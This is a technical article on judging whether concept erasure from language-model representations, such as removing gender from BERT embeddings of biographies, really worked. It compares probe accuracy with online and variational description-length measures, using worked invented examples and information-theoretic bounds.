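# Online and variational codelength as evidence of concept information left after erasure

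## Concept erasure, probes and what accuracy leaves out

Concept erasure edits a machine-learning model's internal representations so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. A representation is the vector of activations, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long, that a model produces for an input. Developers erase concepts mostly for fairness, to stop a system from using a protected attribute. Researchers also do it to find out how much a model relied on the concept.

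The usual way to check whether a concept has been erased is to train a new classifier on the edited representations and see whether its accuracy falls to chance. This is easy to run, but a classifier can do no better than chance while the representations still carry information about the concept. An alternative measure is codelength, the number of bits needed to send the concept labels to someone who already has the representations. The more the representations reveal about the labels, the fewer bits are needed.

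### Gender in biographies

Much of the work on erasure uses the *Bias in Bios* dataset, which contains 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the biographies and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the text. In their invented example, a classifier receives the biography of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse, without the opening sentence, which names her job. It has to predict "nurse" from the rest, which mentions her degree and her years in weight-loss surgery and patient support. The concept label is the gender of each biography's subject, which the pronouns reveal.

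Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A simple classifier based on which words occur in the text recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. A recruiter relying on such a tool would make an existing imbalance worse.

Deleting explicitly gendered words from a text does not remove all the information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", then trained new classifiers to predict gender on a sample balanced by gender and occupation. Accuracy was still 65.5% from the remaining words and 68.2% with a recurrent neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. Words like "husband" still indicate gender, and too many others correlate weakly with it to delete them all. This is why researchers are interested in editing the representation instead of the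 text.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines the goal formally. An eraser is a function that maps the original representation to an edited one. Erasure is perfect when the mutual information between the edited representation and the concept is zero, meaning that someone who sees the edited vector learns nothing about the person's gender. Random vectors would meet that condition, so a useful eraser must also preserve as much other information as possible. Mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, which is one reason people test erasers with classifiers.

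### How erasers work

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes linear directions one after another. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then projects every representation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that don't affect its output. Gender usually leaves traces in many directions, so a second classifier can often still do better than chance. INLP then projects out that classifier's direction, and repeats the process until no linear classifier succeeds. For biographies represented by BERT, a pretrained language model, the paper used 300 classifiers. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier was correct fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

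LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs no iteration. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean representation. Equalising the means has a closed-form solution, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. Among linear edits that equalise the means, this one moves the representations least in average squared distance. On the BERT biographies, it reduced a linear classifier's gender accuracy to the level of guessing, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The proof does not cover nonlinear predictors.

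Adversarial training intervenes earlier, while the model is still learning. In Elazar and Goldberg's (2018) *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, an encoder turns a text into a representation, one classifier uses it for the main task, and a second classifier, the adversary or discriminator, uses it to predict the protected attribute. Training improves the adversary while also changing the encoder so that the adversary fails. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by a negative number on the way back, so the encoder's update works against the adversary. This method produces no separate eraser, and the resulting representation suits one task, whereas INLP and LEACE can edit representations from a finished model for any later use.

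### Probes and the chance-level test

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's frozen representations, meaning that the model no longer changes. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the practice to 2015 studies of word embeddings. The term "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

Early users of probes mostly wanted to show that a model had learned something, such as grammatical tense, and high accuracy is reasonable evidence that the representation contains it. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, but some early work made that inference. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema: "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state".

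Erasure researchers then turned this inference into a definition. Elazar and Goldberg say an attribute has "leaked" if a classifier trained on the representations can predict it better than chance, and is "guarded" if no such classifier can be trained. Ravfogel and colleagues made the definition relative to a class of classifiers, so that an attribute is guarded against that class if no classifier in it does better than always guessing the most common label. When labels are unevenly distributed, researchers may compare the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a guesser's. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) states the convention cautiously: the closer a probe comes to a random predictor, the better the erasure "is presumed to be".

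Whether a concept appears to have been erased depends on the classifier used to test for it. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They expected this, since INLP targets only linear classifiers. More surprisingly, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, performed at chance on the same vectors, so testing with it alone would have suggested that INLP had erased the nonlinear information too.

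### The discriminator that sat at chance

Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that the adversary's accuracy during adversarial training does not prove that a concept has been removed. They trained encoders to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, and used adversaries to remove the author's race, gender or age. They used dialect labels as a proxy for race and balanced the data so that guessing gave 50% accuracy.

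For sentiment and race, the adversary stood at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training it did better still, at 59.7%. The other pairings went the same way:

| Main task and protected attribute | Attacker accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker accuracy after adversarial training |
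|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some information, but for gender it lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than two points, while the adversary's own accuracy stayed around 50%. Stronger adversaries helped unevenly. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

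These were small recurrent networks, and the finding is no longer new. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary, so that adversary's score was misleading. The leak was still clear from the attacker's accuracy. The episode shows that one classifier's failure is not evidence about whether another will fail.

The field took the narrower lesson of training a fresh probe. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) still follow the 2018 protocol. They train a new two-layer network on the edited representations and report how far its accuracy exceeds the majority-class baseline. The test can detect incomplete erasure. Across 39 combinations of language model and concept, LEACE left accuracy an average of 18.3 points above the baseline and INLP 14.1, counting only edits that lowered accuracy on a control task by at most one point. Avitan and colleagues add that these figures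 are measurements under a fixed probe protocol and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

### Where accuracy loses information

Erasure is harder to judge when the fresh probe also scores near chance. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three probe families predict gender from erased biographies with accuracies of 54.3%, 55.6% and 56.8%, against a baseline of 53.7%. All three are used because one family may miss what another detects. The highest score is 3.1 points above the baseline, and accuracy alone can't show whether that gap is a trace of gender or noise. Even a score exactly at the baseline would leave some doubt about whether gender information remained.

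One problem with accuracy is that it depends only on which class the probe ranks highest. Of the surgeons discussed earlier, 14.6% are women. Suppose, for illustration, that an erased representation still splits them into two equal groups, one with 5% women and the other with 24.2%. The best guess is "man" in both groups, so the best probe always guesses "man" and scores 85.4%, the same as the majority baseline. Yet women are almost five times as common in one group as in the other. This problem disappears when there are two classes of equal size, because any real difference between groups then changes some of the best guesses and raises an ideal probe's accuracy above 50%. But real probes are not ideal, and real datasets are rarely balanced within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be guarded in a dataset as a whole but not among the nurses in it.

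Accuracy also describes a probe at a single training set size. Avitan and colleagues train on 7,200 examples per text setting, while the attackers in the 2018 race experiments were trained on about 166,000 tweets. A probe might miss a concept with 7,200 examples and find it with 166,000. Two representations can also give the same final accuracy even if a probe needs only a few hundred examples to learn the concept from one and many thousands to learn it from the other. This difference matters to anyone worried about misuse.

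Raw accuracy can also mislead when it falls far below chance. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a study of erasing the traces of memorised text from language models, describes edits after which a new probe gets almost every label wrong. An auditor looking only at raw accuracy would conclude that the erasure had worked, but flipping the probe's answers would recover almost all the labels. The proposed remedy is to use whichever is larger, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy.

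*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) addresses the problem differently, by measuring training accuracy. If a flexible network cannot fit the labels it trains on, the classes presumably overlap. This test is stronger than held-out accuracy in one respect, but a flexible enough network can memorise labels unrelated to the representations, so the result depends on how flexible a network the experimenter chooses.

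### Counting bits

Most probes assign a probability to each class before they guess one. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit when that probability is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when it is 0.9, and about 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. If a sender and a receiver share the same probe and the same representations, the summed log loss is, to within one bit, the length of the shortest message that conveys all the labels under that probe.

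Without any representations, encoding a two-class label takes 1 bit under a uniform code, or about 0.60 bits per surgeon under a code that uses the overall share of women. A probe that gave the right share of women for each of the two imaginary groups of surgeons would need about 0.54 bits per surgeon. Over 1,000 surgeons, that would shorten the code by about 57 bits without changing accuracy.

Codelength does not magnify a weak signal, however. An attacker that is right 56% of the time, and assigns its guesses a probability of 56%, needs 0.99 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing at random. The six-point gain in accuracy looks more alarming than the 1% reduction in codelength. A probe that is confidently wrong produces a longer code than random guessing, which a careless reader could mistake for very thorough erasure.

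Log loss alone describes one finished probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) dropped the assumption that the receiver already has the probe. They objected that probes can score about as well on tags assigned to words at random as on genuine parts of speech. The sender holds the representations and the labels, the receiver holds only the representations, and the total codelength covers both the labels and the information needed to give the receiver a working probe. In the online version, the sender transmits labels in blocks and the probe is retrained as they arrive. The variational version directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. A concept that is hard to learn therefore has a longer codelength than an easy one, even if the final accuracies match.

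*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* already reports description length alongside probe accuracy and treats a longer description length as a sign of more effective erasure. This interpretation needs testing because a longer description length might mean either that the concept is gone or that learning it now takes more data or a more complex probe. It is also unclear whether description length can reveal remaining concept information when a newly trained probe's accuracy is close to chance, and how much the measurement depends on the experimenter's choice of probe family and the order of the data.

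## How online and variational codelength are computed

Suppose a sender has to transmit 10,000 gender labels. The receiver has the matching representations but no labels to train a probe on, so the codelength must include the bits needed to give the receiver a working probe.

A two-part code sends the probe's weights first and then the labels, which is extremely wasteful for neural networks. A linear probe on representations 768 numbers long has 769 weights, including the constant, and these take 24,608 bits at the usual 32 bits each. That is more than twice the 10,000 bits needed to send the two-class labels without a probe. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives a worse example, in which a network with a million parameters takes 32 million bits, about 200 times the length of the uniform code for the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of images.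 Online and variational coding are two ways to avoid this overhead.

### Online codelength

In online coding the sender never transmits the weights. The two sides agree beforehand on the form of the probe, its training procedure, a random seed and a block schedule. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the labels of the first block with the uniform code, at log2 K bits per label for K classes, because the receiver has nothing to train on yet.
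2. Both sides train the probe on the first block. They start from the same seed and follow the same procedure, so they end up with identical probes.
3. The sender encodes the labels of the second block using the probabilities that this probe assigns to them. The cost is the probe's log loss on the block. The receiver uses the same probe to decode the labels.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, use it for the next block, and continue until the data runs out.

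As a formula, the online codelength is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is a representation and $y_j$ its label, the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

The experimenter computes the codelength without sending a message, by training the probe on growing portions of the data, measuring its log loss on the next portion each time, and adding up the losses. Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1 percent of the dataset and double that share five times, to 3.2 percent. The remaining blocks end at 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 percent. Because the training set grows quickly, ten probes are enough. With 10,000 labels, they train on 10,005 examples in total, about as many as a single probe trained on the whole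 dataset.

Voita and Titov credit the idea to Rissanen's *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation* (1984), which established a connection between codes and prediction. Blier and Ollivier credit Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), on what he called the prequential approach to statistics. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS tutorial *Prequential Analysis*, "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential", and the main attraction of the approach is that no observation ever contributes to its own forecast. A probe therefore gains nothing by merely memorising its training labels, because its codelength depends on how well it predicts labels it hasn't seen.

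The code works only if the receiver can reproduce every step of training, so Blier and Ollivier require a shared random seed and an explicit stopping rule. Voita and Titov's standard probes stop when the loss on a separate development set no longer improves, so their receiver would also need that set's labels. Their codelength leaves out the bits needed to send those labels. This makes the total slightly too low, but it matters little when comparing two representations with the same development set.

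### An invented example

The example below uses invented numbers for 10,000 labels, half from each class, under Voita and Titov's schedule. Losses are in bits per label.

| Labels in block | Examples the probe trained on | Loss before erasure | Bits before | Loss after erasure | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 1.30 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 16 | 1.25 | 25 |
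| 40 | 40 | 0.70 | 28 | 1.20 | 48 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.60 | 48 | 1.15 | 92 |
| 160 | 160 | 0.50 | 80 | 1.10 | 176 |
| 305 | 320 | 0.45 | 137 | 1.05 | 320 |
| 625 | 625 | 0.40 | 250 | 1.02 | 638 |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 0.35 | 438 | 1.00 | 1,250 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.32 | 800 | 0.98 | 2,450 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.30 | 1,500 | 0.96 | 4,800 |
| **10,000** | | | **3,316** | | **9,822** |

The uniform code takes 10,000 bits. Compression, which is the uniform codelength divided by the measured one, is therefore 3.0 before erasure and 1.02 after it. (Blier and Ollivier define their compression ratio the other way up, so in their tables smaller is better.)

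The bottom rows show that some information about the concept remains, even though a compression of 1.02 looks like almost complete erasure. The last probe needs 0.96 bits per label. A probe that was equally confident about every label, and right as often as its probabilities implied, would have that loss at an accuracy of about 62%. In this invented example, an ordinary accuracy test would have shown the remaining information more clearly than the compression figure.

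Part of the reason is that the early probes do worse than guessing. Between the second block and the eighth, they use 72 bits more than the uniform code would. The tenth block saves 50 bits, so after 5,000 labels the running total is 5,022 bits, still 22 more than the uniform code. The overall saving of 178 bits depends entirely on the final block, which saves 200. If the experimenter had stopped at 5,000 labels, the compression would have been slightly below 1, even though the probe had already begun to detect the concept.

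The schedule also gives the last block the most weight, since it contains half of all the labels. A probe trained on the other half codes them. The block before it contains another quarter, coded by a probe trained on the first quarter. Online codelength therefore mostly measures how well the probe does when trained on a quarter or half of the data, and how quickly it learns from the first hundred examples barely affects the total.

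### Overconfidence in the early blocks

A probe trained on ten examples with hundreds of dimensions can usually separate them perfectly, and ordinary training then makes it assign high probabilities to its predictions. If its predictions on new examples are in fact random but it assigns each a probability of 79%, the codelength averages 1.3 bits per label. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) lists the risk of severe overfitting on small training sets among the main obstacles to using the method with neural networks.

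Blier and Ollivier observed the effect in image classification, where it is known as the catch-up phenomenon. After about 1,000 images, one of their networks encoded new CIFAR-10 labels in fewer bits than the uniform code, but its running total did not fall below the uniform code's until 5,000 images. Their remedy is to let the sender use whichever model gives the shortest code for each block and transmit the list of choices. This shortened the CIFAR-10 code from 45,300 bits to 34,600. In the invented example, the sender could use the uniform code up to the ninth block and the probe after that. Naming one switching point among eleven blocks takes about 3.5 bits, so the total would fall from 9,822 bits to about 9,753.

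Another remedy is calibration, which scales the probe's confidence up or down without changing which class it predicts. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) describes a version that uses each new batch of examples first to measure the loss, then to adjust a single number that controls confidence, and then to train the network. The code remains valid because the adjustment never uses a label before the sender has transmitted it, so the receiver can follow every step.

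Both remedies stop the probe from wasting bits before it has learned anything, but they add no information about the concept. They matter most after erasure, when the probe saves few bits to offset the wasted ones. An experimenter who uses one has to use it on both the original and the erased representations, or part of the measured difference will come from the remedy.

### Variational codelength

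Variational coding does send the weights, but it saves bits by sending them imprecisely. Most weights in a network can change a little without affecting its predictions, so they don't need 32 bits of precision each. The sender instead describes a probability distribution over weights, which is narrow for a weight that has to be exact and wide for one that hardly matters.

Both sides agree in advance on a prior, a distribution $\alpha$ that doesn't depend on the labels. The sender then trains on all the labels at once and arrives at another distribution, $\beta$. The codelength is

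$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\,[\ell(\theta)]$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained distribution has moved from the prior and gives the codelength of the weights. In the second term, $\ell(\theta)$ is the total log loss on the labels of a probe with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over probes drawn from $\beta$. Training adjusts $\beta$ to minimise the sum. Here the probe is trained on the labels it codes, but memorising them requires precise weights, which increase the first term.

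The bits-back argument justifies using the KL divergence as the codelength of the weights, even though a sender can transmit only a particular set of weights, not a distribution. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the scheme to Wallace in 1990 and its name to Hinton and van Camp. As Hinton and van Camp (1993) describe it in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, the sender uses a string of random bits to draw one precise value for each weight from $\beta$. The sender transmits those values with a code based on the prior, followed by the labels coded with the resulting probe. Once the receiver has decoded the weights and then the labels, it has everything the sender trained on, so it can run the same training, arrive at the same $\beta$, and work out which random bits produced the weights. Those bits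 could have been any other message the sender wanted to deliver, so it is fair to subtract their length from the codelength, which on average leaves the KL divergence for the weights.

As an invented example, suppose a weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training gives it a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The sender rounds weights to the nearest 0.001. Sending a value takes about 12.0 bits on average, and the receiver recovers about 8.7 random bits, so the net codelength is 3.3 bits. Rounding ten times more finely increases the bits sent and the bits recovered equally, so the net codelength doesn't change. If the weight mattered so little that training left it at the prior's mean and standard deviation, the receiver would recover as many bits as were sent, and the weight would add nothing to the codelength.

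The experimenter never computes the refund, because the training loss is already the codelength. Minimising it is the same calculation as variational inference, a standard way of training networks with uncertain weights. Any choice of $\beta$ gives a valid code, and the shortest code uses the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution that follows from the prior and the labels by Bayes' rule. That distribution is usually too complicated to compute, so experimenters use a simpler one, typically treating every weight as independent. Honkela and Valpola show that this makes the code too long by exactly the divergence between the simpler distribution and the true posterior. A longer variational code may therefore reflect a poorer approximation as well as a weaker trace of the concept, which is a problem for measuring erasure.

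It is less clear how much the choice of prior matters. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which uses online coding, says a drawback of the variational method is that its result depends strongly on the prior and on the type of distribution used for the weights. But Blier and Ollivier tried several bell-curve priors in their image experiments and got similar results with all of them.

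### Layers that prune themselves

Voita and Titov compute variational codelength with a method from *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017). The method replaces the probe's ordinary layers with layers whose prior favours few neurons.

All the weights in a group, such as those attached to one neuron, are multiplied by a shared, uncertain scale. Training learns the scale's mean and variance, and the ratio of the variance to the squared mean measures how noisy the neuron is. A neuron whose scale is mostly noise can't help the probe predict anything, so removing it does little harm. Louizos and colleagues therefore delete every neuron whose ratio exceeds a threshold. With one of their two priors, their approximate formula gives a codelength of about 4.2 bits for a scale with a ratio of 0.01 and less than 0.1 bits for a ratio of 10. The weights themselves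 take additional bits, as in the example above. Training therefore pushes a neuron towards pure noise unless it shortens the code for the labels by more bits than it adds.

The variational method produces both a codelength and a probe pruned to the size warranted by the labels. Voita and Titov train these probes for 200 passes through the data because pruning takes a long time.

The prior in this calculation gives every order of magnitude the same weight. Its total probability is infinite, so it doesn't strictly define a code, and the number of bits depends on a convention that a neuron of pure noise adds zero bits. The convention is the same before and after erasure, so absolute codelengths call for more caution than the differences between them.

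Variational codelength can miss faint traces of a concept when there are too few labels. Suppose a probe on the erased representations would save 100 bits on the labels, but describing its weights takes 120. The shortest variational code then ignores the representations, and the result looks the same as if nothing were left. With more labels, the saving would grow faster than the number of bits needed to describe the weights, and the trace would eventually shorten the code.

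The online code is easier for most experimenters to implement, since it needs only an ordinary probe and a loop. The variational code requires different layers and a different loss, but unlike the online codelength, its formula doesn't depend on the order of the examples. The two codelengths agreed in Voita and Titov's experiments on linguistic labels but not in Blier and Ollivier's experiments on images.

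### Label cost and model cost

A codelength combines the bits needed to encode the labels once the probe is known with the bits needed to obtain the probe. The variational formula has a term for each, but an online codelength has no separate term for the probe, so the experimenter has to work out the split afterwards.

Voita and Titov split the online codelength into a data part and a model part by training one more probe on the whole dataset and measuring its log loss on the same data. That loss is the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the final probe. They treat the rest of the online codelength as the model part. Blier and Ollivier interpret this remainder as the amount of information about the data that the trained weights contain. They argued informally that the message must contain a description of the model, since the receiver ends up with both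 the labels and the trained network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes this argument formal by proving that the prequential regret, the excess bits that come from learning the model along the way, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters.

Measuring the final loss on the training data can be misleading after erasure, because a flexible probe can memorise 10,000 labels that have nothing to do with the representations. If its training loss fell to 0.1 bits per label, the hypothetical codelength of 9,822 bits would split into 1,000 bits for the labels and 8,822 for the model. The probe would then appear to have learned a huge amount about gender, when it had only memorised the labels.

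Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this by using the final probe's loss on held-out examples. Their excess description length is the online codelength minus the product of the number of training labels and that probe's average held-out loss. It is close to zero for random labels, because training can't shorten the code for new random labels. They also prove that it can't be negative on average, as long as training doesn't tend to make predictions on new data worse.

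The last block of the invented example can stand in for held-out data, since its probe had not seen those labels. On that basis the codelength divides as follows:

| | Label cost | Model cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 3,000 | 316 | 3,316 |
| After erasure | 9,600 | 222 | 9,822 |

The whole increase is in the label cost, because the probe predicts gender poorly even with 5,000 training examples. After a different eraser, the probe might learn nothing from the first 1,250 examples, reach 0.6 bits per label with 2,500, and return to 0.3 bits with 5,000. The total would be 5,500 bits and the compression 1.8, but the label cost would still be 3,000 bits, so all of the increase would be model cost. Anyone with 5,000 labelled examples could recover gender as well as before, even though the compression suggests that the eraser removed a good part of the information. Two erasers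 can therefore lengthen the code for different reasons, and only the split between label cost and model cost, or the losses on each block, can distinguish them.

### What to compare a codelength with

A codelength means little unless it is compared with the number of bits needed to encode the same labels if the representations contained no information about them. The usual reference is the uniform code, which takes n log2 K bits for n labels from K classes. It is a good reference only when the classes are balanced.

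Suppose 90% of the labels belong to one of two classes. A code based only on the class frequencies uses 0.469 bits per label, or 4,690 bits for 10,000 labels, plus at most 14 bits to tell the receiver how many labels each class has. The uniform code uses 10,000 bits, so this is a compression of 2.1 without any information from the representations. Compression of 2.1 after erasure is therefore not evidence that any of the concept is left. For skewed labels, the right baseline is the class-prior code, and the result to report is the reduction in bits relative to it. If the codelength before erasure was 4,000 bits, the representations reduced it by 690 bits, which is the most that an eraser could be expected to remove.

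How much this matters depends on the data. In the erased biographies mentioned earlier, the larger gender makes up 53.7% of the labels, so the class-prior codelength is 0.996 bits per label and the two baselines are nearly equal. Among the surgeons alone, the class-prior codelength is only 0.60 bits per label, so the baselines differ considerably.

The class-prior code is still an idealised baseline. A real probe has to learn the class frequencies from the early blocks, and it also overfits, so its codelength can be well above the class-prior code when the representations contain no information about the labels. To measure this excess, the experimenter shuffles the labels among the representations and reruns the pipeline with the same probe, training procedure and block schedule. Shuffling preserves the class frequencies but removes any connection between a representation and its label. Suppose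 that in the invented example the shuffled labels took 10,120 bits. The real labels took 9,822 bits, so the erased representations would save 298 bits relative to the shuffled labels, compared with 178 bits relative to the uniform code.

Several shuffles are better than one because they also show how much the total varies by chance. It makes sense to run them separately on the original and erased representations, because an eraser can change the vectors' scale or their effective number of dimensions, and either may change how badly a probe overfits.

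The variational code behaves differently from the online code when the inputs don't predict the labels. When Blier and Ollivier trained a variational network on handwritten digits with random labels, the codelength settled at that of the uniform code and the weights ended up containing no information. After complete erasure, a variational codelength should therefore be close to that of the uniform or class-prior code, while an online codelength will often be longer, so a compression of 1.0 doesn't mean the same thing under the two methods.

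Blier and Ollivier prove that if labels are independent and uniformly random, the chance that any code saves more than a handful of bits over the baseline is tiny, and each additional bit halves it. For a saving of 178 bits, the probability is far below one in a billion. So the compression of 1.02 in the example, though small, would be overwhelming evidence that some connection between the representations and gender remained. The proof assumes that the labels are random given the representations, so it doesn't apply if someone fitted the eraser to the same labels, because the edited representations then depend on them.

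## Theory: what a codelength can and cannot reveal after erasure

If a code that uses the erased representations needs fewer bits than the class-prior code, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the representations still contain information about the concept. If it needs as many bits or more, the information may or may not be gone. Both conclusions follow from an upper limit on how many bits any code can save.

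### Mutual information limits the saving

Let $X$ be an erased representation and $Y$ its label. The class-prior code uses $H(Y)$ bits per label on average, where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits. Suppose that $p(y \mid x)$ is the true share of people with label $y$ among those with representation $x$, and that a probe gives this label a probability of $q(y \mid x)$. The probe's expected log loss is

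$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X)] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X)\big)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal probe, which knew the true shares. The KL divergence is the penalty for the real probe's errors, and it is never negative. Subtracting the expected loss from $H(Y)$ gives the expected saving per label:

$$H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X)] = I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X)\big) \;\le\; I(X;Y)$$

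Here $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ is the mutual information. The saving equals it only when the probe's probabilities are exactly right.

In online coding, each probe learns only from earlier labels, so if the examples are independent draws, the equation holds for every label. The expected total saving is the mutual information multiplied by the number of labels, minus the accumulated penalties, so it cannot exceed the first term. Voita and Titov state this limit for any method of transmitting the labels, including variational coding. An expected saving of 500 bits over 10,000 labels therefore means the representations contain at least 0.05 bits of information per label.

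The absence of a saving does not show that the concept information is gone, because the penalties have no upper limit. For instance, a representation might contain each person's gender in encrypted form. Anyone with the key could read every label, so the mutual information would be as high as possible, but no practical probe would learn the key.

Ordinary learning also adds bits to the codelength. By a standard approximation, learning a weight from n examples adds about half of log2 n bits. With 10,000 labels, that is 6.6 bits per weight, or about 5,100 bits for a linear probe with 769 weights. Early stopping and penalties on large weights can reduce this considerably, but if an eraser leaves only a few hundred bits of information, learning to find it may still add more bits than that.

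### A leak that accuracy misses

Suppose 10% of 10,000 people belong to a minority class, and erasure leaves one feature related to the concept in the representation. The feature is present for 20% of the people, of whom 30% belong to the minority class, and absent for the rest, of whom 5% do.

| Rows | Number | Minority labels | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 2,000 | 600 | 0.881 | 1,763 |
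| Feature absent | 8,000 | 400 | 0.286 | 2,291 |
| All rows, using the feature | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.405 | 4,054 |
| All rows, class-prior code | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.469 | 4,690 |

The majority class is the best guess whether or not a person has the feature, so even an ideal probe only matches the baseline accuracy of 90%. But people with the feature are six times as likely to belong to the minority class, so an ideal probe would save 0.064 bits per label, or about 636 bits in total. This is 14% of the uncertainty about the labels.

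Balanced accuracy would also reveal this leak. A classifier that predicted "minority" whenever the feature was present would correctly identify 60% of the minority and 84% of the majority. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be 72%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its plain accuracy would fall to 82%.

The 636 bits are also what an ideal probe would save if learning its parameters took no bits. A probe that was given the feature's location and only had to learn the two minority shares would use about 13 bits on learning and keep almost the whole saving. By the same approximation, a linear probe with 769 weights would use about 5,100 bits, eight times the possible saving. The saving grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the bits used on learning grow only with its logarithm, so the two would be equal for this probe at about 100,000 labels. With 10,000 labels,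 its codelength could suggest complete erasure even though the feature was present.

### How strong the evidence is

A measured saving might be due to luck, and there is a simple limit on how likely that is. Let $P_0$ be the probability that the reference code assigns to the whole sequence of labels, and $Q$ the probability that the probes assign to it. The saving is $\log_2(Q/P_0)$ bits. Suppose the labels have nothing to do with the representations and occur with the probabilities that the reference code assumes. Then the average value of $Q/P_0$ is the sum of $P_0 \times Q/P_0$ over all possible label sequences, which is the sum of $Q$ and so at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach $2^k$ with probability at most $2^{-k}$. The result is therefore

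$$\Pr(\text{saving} \ge k \text{ bits}) \le 2^{-k}$$

This is the no-hypercompression inequality. In *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Grünwald explains it with a counting argument. There are too few short messages for more than a tiny share of all possible sequences to have one. *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* (2018) puts the probability of saving 10 bits under the reference model below one in a thousand, 20 bits below one in a million, and 30 bits below one in a billion.

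In the earlier invented example, the inequality limits the probability that independent labels would save 178 bits by chance to about 1 in 4 × 10^53. This is strong evidence that some information remains, although compression, which measures how much remains, was only 1.02. At the same saving of 0.018 bits per label, 100 labels would save 1.8 bits, and independent labels could save that much by chance up to 29% of the time.

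With odds like these, a broken assumption is far more likely than luck. The inequality assumes that the labels are independent of each other and of the representations, and duplicates violate this. If a biography appears twice, a flexible probe can memorise the first copy and use it to predict the label of the second. In a balanced dataset, each copy predicted this way can save up to one bit, so 178 duplicates could account for the whole saving.

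If the true class frequencies are unknown, the experimenter can calculate the reference codelength from the frequencies observed in the data. No other fixed frequencies would give those labels a shorter code, so this can only understate the saving, and the limit holds whatever the true frequencies are. If someone deliberately balanced the data by selecting exactly 5,000 people of each gender, a code could use that fact to save about 7 bits, which leaves at least 171 of the 178 bits as evidence.

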